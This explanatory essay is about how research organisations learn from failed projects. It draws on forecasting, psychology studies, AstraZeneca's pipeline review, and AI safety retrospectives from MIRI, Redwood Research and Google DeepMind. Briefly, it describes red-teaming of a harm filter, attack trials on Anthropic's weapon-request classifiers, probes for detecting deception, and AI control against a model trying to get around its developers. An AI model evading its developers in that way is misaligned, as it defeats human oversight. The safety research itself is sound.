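A lab can learn more from the same ten projects if somebody writes down a probability for each one at the start. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − result)²

The lab scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 after a failure and 0.64 after a success. The lab averages the scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better.

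Suppose two of the ten projects succeed. One forecaster gave all ten a 20 percent chance, and her average score is 0.16. Another gave 50 percent to three projects, including the two that succeeded, and 5 percent to the other seven. His average is 0.08. Both expected about two successes, so neither was overconfident overall, but he was better at telling which projects would work. A lab needs that skill to choose its next bets, but with only ten projects, his better score may have been luck.

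It takes many more bets to find out whether someone's probabilities are generally too high. Suppose a forecaster's "20 percent" bets really succeed 10 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly flagging an accurate forecaster, a lab needs more than 80 finished bets. If the true rate is 5 percent, about 30 are enough. At the same 5 percent risk, a forecaster's "20 percent" bets would have to fail 14 times in a row before the failures alone counted against her.

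A lab that finishes eight large bets a year would need ten years to get 80 results. It can get feedback sooner by forecasting milestones, such as whether a pilot will beat a simple method on at least three of five test sets by June. But milestones in the same project tend to fail together, so a dozen forecasts about one project provide less information than a dozen about separate projects.

Researchers also have a reason to give high forecasts if the forecasts help them win computing power. The lab should collect forecasts from people outside the project too, and record how accurate each person's forecasts are.

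### Whether people learn from their own failures

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested how well people learn from failure in five experiments with 1,674 people, reported in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). Each question had only two possible answers, so participants could work out the correct one whether they were told they were right or wrong. Yet those who were told they were wrong did worse on a later test. According to Eskreis-Winkler in *Oops!*, one study gave more than 300 telemarketers a quiz about customer service, a subject that mattered to their jobs.

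Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-image. In line with this, participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. The researchers' later review, *You think failure is hard? So is learning from it*, compares this reaction to investors who stop checking their accounts when the market falls.

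The effect depends on the situation. *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) repeated one of the tasks with 520 people. When participants earned money for each correct test answer, those who had been told they were wrong did much worse than the others (*d* = 1.23). When participants started with the full amount and lost money for each mistake, the gap was small enough to be due to chance (*d* = 0.26), even though the payments were identical. Telling people the right answer outright also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker.

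The task itself may also be flawed. Participants guessed, for example, which of two invented symbols meant an animal. The test then asked the reverse, which symbol meant a nonliving object. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people who ignore the feedback may stay consistent with their first answer, which the test marks as correct after a success and wrong after a failure. If 60 percent of each group take in the feedback and the rest answer consistently, everyone in the success group will pass but only 60 percent of the failure group will, even though both groups learned equally well. So these experiments are weak evidence that failure makes people stop learning.

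Evidence from surgeons is consistent with the original experiments. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 cases of a new kind of bypass operation in which the heart keeps beating. It counted a patient's death in the hospital as a failure. Each earlier death under a surgeon's care was associated with about 19 percent higher odds that the surgeon's next patient would die, and each earlier success with about 0.7 percent lower odds. Each death under another surgeon at the same hospital was associated with 3.5 percent lower odds, though this result was borderline significant.

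Like the study of rocket launches, this study predicts each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. The flaw in that method makes people appear to learn from failure, so it cannot explain why the surgeons did worse after their own failures. But a surgeon whose skills were declining, or who took on sicker patients over time, would show the same pattern. KC and colleagues found no link between surgeons' past failures and the recorded risks of their later patients, which makes sicker patients a less likely explanation but does not test whether the surgeons' skills were declining.

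A setback can also be followed by better work. In 2019 Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared young scientists who had narrowly missed a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health with others who had narrowly won one. The two groups had similar records beforehand. Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by those who had missed were among the most cited in their field, compared with 13.3 percent for the winners. More of the rejected scientists dropped out, which could have left a stronger group behind, but the gap remained when the researchers removed the weakest winners to compensate. The study shows that people can recover from a rejection, but not that they learned from it, since they may just have worked harder.

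The results for other people's failures suggest an easy precaution, which is to have someone from another project lead the review of a failed bet while the team supplies the facts.

### Why failing projects continue

People often take a long time to learn from a failing project because nobody admits that it is failing. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, some business students chose which of a company's two divisions should receive research money, while others were told that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million, while the others gave it about $9 million. Both groups had the same figures, so the extra money seems to have come from a wish to justify the first decision.

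People may also continue because they would lose their jobs if they stopped. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs and found that small companies with no successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first stage of human trials to the second, where their drugs had worse results. The pattern was stronger at small companies with plenty of cash. An established company can drop a weak drug and move its staff to another, but a company with only one drug may have to close.

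AI labs have plenty of other projects, so their researchers face less of this pressure. A team leader who has spent two years arguing for a method may still feel it, especially if the lab gives the computing power to a rival team when the project ends.

### AstraZeneca's review of its own failures

In 2011, the drug company AstraZeneca finished one of the most thorough reviews of failed research that any company has published. The review covered its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, and the company published the findings in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014).

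AstraZeneca's drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, unusually often. They failed the second, which tests whether a drug works, unusually often too. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) summarizes the reasons. In 40 percent of the projects that ended because the drug did not work, teams said they had lacked clear data linking the drug's target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Among second-phase projects whose target had a known genetic link to the disease in humans, 27 percent failed, compared with 57 percent of the others.

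Managers had also judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so the teams pushed forward anything that met minimal standards. They kept back-up molecules in case the main one failed, but many were only slight variations on it, so they did little to spread the risk. One project had seven back-ups, and all seven failed because of the same toxic effect.

Hindsight may have affected some of these findings. A team looking back on a failed drug can easily remember more doubt than it had at the time. The findings about genetic evidence and near-identical back-ups are more trustworthy, because reviewers could check them without relying on anyone's memory.

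From the review AstraZeneca drew five criteria, which it calls the five Rs:

- Right target: is there good evidence that the target plays a part in the disease?
- Right tissue: does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to act?
- Right safety: is there a wide enough gap between a helpful dose and a harmful one?
- Right patient: can doctors identify the people most likely to benefit?
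- Right commercial potential: will the drug offer enough over existing treatments for anyone to pay for it?

The company added culture as a sixth factor. It wanted teams to look for the truth about a drug instead of trying to keep it in development.

AstraZeneca later reported that the share of its candidate drugs that made it through the third and last phase of trials had risen from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) gives an industry average of 6 percent. The rise is impressive and the five questions are sensible, but there are several reasons to doubt that they caused all of it.

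One reason is that the company tested far fewer molecules. PharmaTimes notes that the number entering the third phase stayed the same. Suppose a company starts testing 100 molecules and four succeed. If it starts with 21 and the same four succeed, its success rate rises from 4 to 19 percent, but patients get no more drugs. The company would still save the cost of 79 failures, which is a large gain. It might also drop a few drugs that would have worked, without anyone ever finding out.

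If a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, many of the drugs that finished their last trials between 2012 and 2016 must have entered AstraZeneca's pipeline before the company adopted the new criteria in 2011. The criteria could have affected how the company tested these drugs and which it dropped, but not how it first chose them.

The company made many other changes at the same time. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) list changes in how it validated targets, modeled doses, selected patients and assessed safety. They argue that the figures cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Several of these scientists belong to groups that oppose animal testing and were answering a critic who had cited AstraZeneca's success, but they are right on this point. The mix of drugs also matters. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the data cover well-established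 targets and conventional kinds of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a harder test.

Finally, a company is most likely to overhaul its research after an unusually bad period, when results would probably have improved anyway. That could explain a recovery from 4 percent to the industry's 6 percent, but it could hardly explain a rise to 19 percent. The review probably helped, but how much is unknown. AstraZeneca could have learned more by introducing the criteria in one disease area at a time, in random order, and comparing the areas that had them with those that did not yet.

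### Three retrospectives from AI safety

AI safety organizations have published a few frank accounts of research bets that disappointed them. Three of the best known come from Redwood Research, Google DeepMind, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI safety since the early 2000s.

| | MIRI, 2020 | Redwood Research, 2022 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
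| Bet | Build new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start | Train a filter against hostile examples until it almost never fails | Use sparse autoencoders to read a model's internal concepts |
| Finding | Too little progress to justify keeping it as the main focus | Attackers needed twice as long, but random failures were as common as before | A much simpler method detected harmful requests better |
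| Change | Leaders began looking for other approaches | The group reassessed its results and later moved to other work | The team gave the method lower priority |

In 2017, MIRI began new research directions as an alternative to the way developers train today's models. In 2018, it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default, partly because they might speed up the development of dangerous AI. In 2020, it wrote that progress had been slow and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work. It has since moved mainly into public communication and policy, and does not seem to have resumed this research. Because MIRI never published the details, outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was wrong or the team was too small, and anyone with a similar idea will have to start from the beginning.

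Redwood wanted a system so reliable that nobody could get it to make a particular kind of mistake. It chose an artificial task, in which a model continued a story and a filter had to reject any continuation where somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for examples that fooled the filter, and researchers trained the filter on those examples. The training increased the time contractors needed to find each new failure with the help of a software tool from 13 minutes to 26. But the filter still failed as often as before on ordinary text, and some failures were glaring.

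In its first post about the project, in May 2022, Redwood presented the result as a success. That September, it admitted in a second post that the first had been too positive in tone and that the project had fallen well short of its goal. It added that the project had not ruled out the approach, because poor training choices might explain the shortfall. This caveat was unusually useful because readers could otherwise have taken the project as proof that such filters don't work.

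Similar filters have since become much better. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on every question, though some succeeded in a later public trial. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Stronger models probably contributed, but Anthropic also used different training data and had a different goal, so this doesn't prove that Redwood was merely too early. Redwood now works mostly on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to get around its developers.

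### How sparse autoencoders lost favor

Google DeepMind's case needs more explanation. As a language model reads text, it represents each word internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers seldom mean anything, because the model uses the same ones for many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

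activations ≈ baseline + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each *f* is the strength with which that pattern is present. In the standard version, training minimizes two things together:

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term makes the sum match the original list, the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then try to name each pattern by reading the texts that strongly activate it. If a pattern reliably stood for deception or a request for poison, a lab could watch for it.

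In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from those in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labeled examples and flags a request when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The probe did better and took little compute. Because of this and related work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

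Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that should have favored them, such as having very few labeled examples, and found that simple methods generally did as well. Two of the researchers had already published a more hopeful post, but in a second, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that their results were "now substantially more negative".

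The method's weaknesses had been easy to miss because most studies measured the wrong thing. They checked how well the dictionary reproduced the original activations, and assumed that a good copy meant the method had found the model's real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on artificial data with known concepts. In the paper's final version, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts. AstraZeneca had made a similar mistake when it counted compounds in testing instead of asking whether they were likely to work.

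In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that researchers have overcorrected. A probe needs examples of what it detects, so a sparse autoencoder can still be useful for finding dangers nobody has thought to label, even if a probe is better at finding known ones. Google DeepMind has not abandoned sparse autoencoders entirely, and it released a new collection of them for its open models in December 2025.

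The simpler method has done well. In January 2026, members of the same Google DeepMind team reported that the company was using probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and explained how they had adapted them to long conversations, where earlier versions failed. Anthropic's newer filter also relies partly on probes. Google DeepMind's failed bet led fairly directly to something useful because the team had compared its favorite method with a simpler one.

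### A retrospective, step by step

A lab can prepare for a retrospective before a project begins. Suppose a team wants six months and a large computing budget to develop a method for detecting deception from a model's activations.

**1. The team and two people outside it write a forecast.** They define success precisely, estimate its chance and give their reasons. For example, they might count the method as a success if it catches at least 20 percent more deceptive answers than a linear probe at the same rate of false alarms. A short premortem can help them think of ways the project might fail.

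**2. The team sets a stopping rule.** It agrees on a small pilot and on the result that would end the project. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training because it had seen a specific sign of trouble. A research direction that is slowly stalling seldom produces such a sign, so the lab has to decide in advance what will count as one.

A pilot can save a lot of money even if it is often wrong. Suppose one idea in five is good, and a pilot costs a tenth of the full project. Good ideas pass it 80 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent. Of 100 ideas, 40 will pass, and 16 of those will be good. The lab spends the equivalent of 10 full projects on pilots and 36 on finishing the ideas that passed. That is about 2.9 projects for each success, compared with five without the pilot. The pilot also makes the lab drop four of its 20 good ideas, so the lab should keep a record of what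 failed and why.

Someone outside the team should decide whether the project has met the rule. In Staw's experiment, students gave more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, and a team that is allowed to move its own deadline will often do so.

**3. Judging the decision before explaining the result.** People who don't know how the project ended should first rate the original plan, to avoid outcome bias. The lab then chooses the best explanation of the failure. The table lists the evidence that would support each explanation.

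| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Repeated runs with different random starting points give very different results, and some succeed | Repeat the key experiment enough times to get a clear answer |
| Wrong idea | A carefully built version fails even on easy cases where it should work | Stop, and publish the result |
| Poor execution | Another engineer finds a bug, or the code fails on a problem with a known answer | Fix the fault and rerun the smallest useful test |
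| Bad timing | Results improve steadily with stronger models but are not yet good enough | Stop, and write down when to try again |

More than one explanation may apply, and if the lab cannot decide which do, it should give each a probability. Redwood could not rule out poor execution. Google DeepMind's work suggests that the sparse autoencoders of the time were the wrong idea for detecting known kinds of harmful request, but it is weaker evidence about their other uses. None of these explanations shows whether funding the project was a mistake.

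**4. Decide when to try again.** "Revisit when models improve" is too vague, because models improve every few months. A better plan would be to repeat the two-day pilot on each new model and reopen the project if the method beats the probe. The lab would need to keep the code and test data working and assign someone to run the pilot. Similarly, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* considers further work on sparse autoencoders reasonable for people who have a promising new direction, as long as they don't mistake that for evidence that the current versions are good.

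AstraZeneca's work on olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, is a good example of a second attempt made for a specific reason. The company stopped developing the drug in 2011 after disappointing results. Researchers then looked separately at patients with mutations in the BRCA genes and found a much larger benefit. AstraZeneca restarted the program because it now knew which patients to treat, and US regulators approved the drug in 2014.

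Bad timing is also the most comfortable explanation for a team, because it means the idea was right. The lab should therefore forecast the odds of success anew for each attempt and lower them after each failure. If an idea has failed on four generations of models without getting closer to its goal, bad timing probably wasn't the problem.

### Whether to publish what did not work

Researchers have little reason to write up a failure, and journals often prefer successes. In early 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted how few negative results there were on sparse autoencoders, though they had been one of the field's most popular topics. Google DeepMind's researchers released their own negative results as an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. Without such posts, newcomers see mainly the successes and overestimate a method's chances of working.

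Labs can waste considerable effort repeating each other's failed bets. If five labs each put ten people on the same bad idea for six months, they spend 25 person-years on it. If the first lab published its result before the others began, the other four could save up to 20 of those person-years.

Companies have a reason to keep failed bets secret, because rivals could learn which directions to avoid without paying for the research themselves. Details of a method that nearly worked may also help others build more powerful models, which was part of MIRI's reason for secrecy. These arguments are strong for research on making models more capable but much weaker for research on detecting deception or blocking misuse, because every lab benefits if the others' models are safer.

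Publishing a negative result can also do harm if the result is wrong. Other people may drop a good idea because one team executed it badly, and then nobody will discover the error. The team should report how hard it tried, which versions it tested and what would change its mind, and should include the code where that is safe. With those details, a reader could distinguish a result like Google DeepMind's, in which a simple method clearly performed better, from one like Redwood's, in which the approach might have worked if another team had tried it.

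Before a lab knows the results of its safety research, it could commit to publishing them after a fixed delay of perhaps six months, with a short list of acceptable reasons for holding something back. If it decided case by case, it would tend to publish the successes and find reasons to delay the rest.

Other labs would still have to use what they read. In the study of heart surgeons, surgeons seemed to improve after a colleague's patient died at their own hospital, but deaths at other hospitals made no detectable difference. Surgeons hear about their colleagues' failures and can ask what went wrong. To get the same benefit from another lab's failed project, a lab could ask any team proposing a similar one to find the earlier attempt, talk to the people who made it and explain what will be different this time before the lab approves the project.
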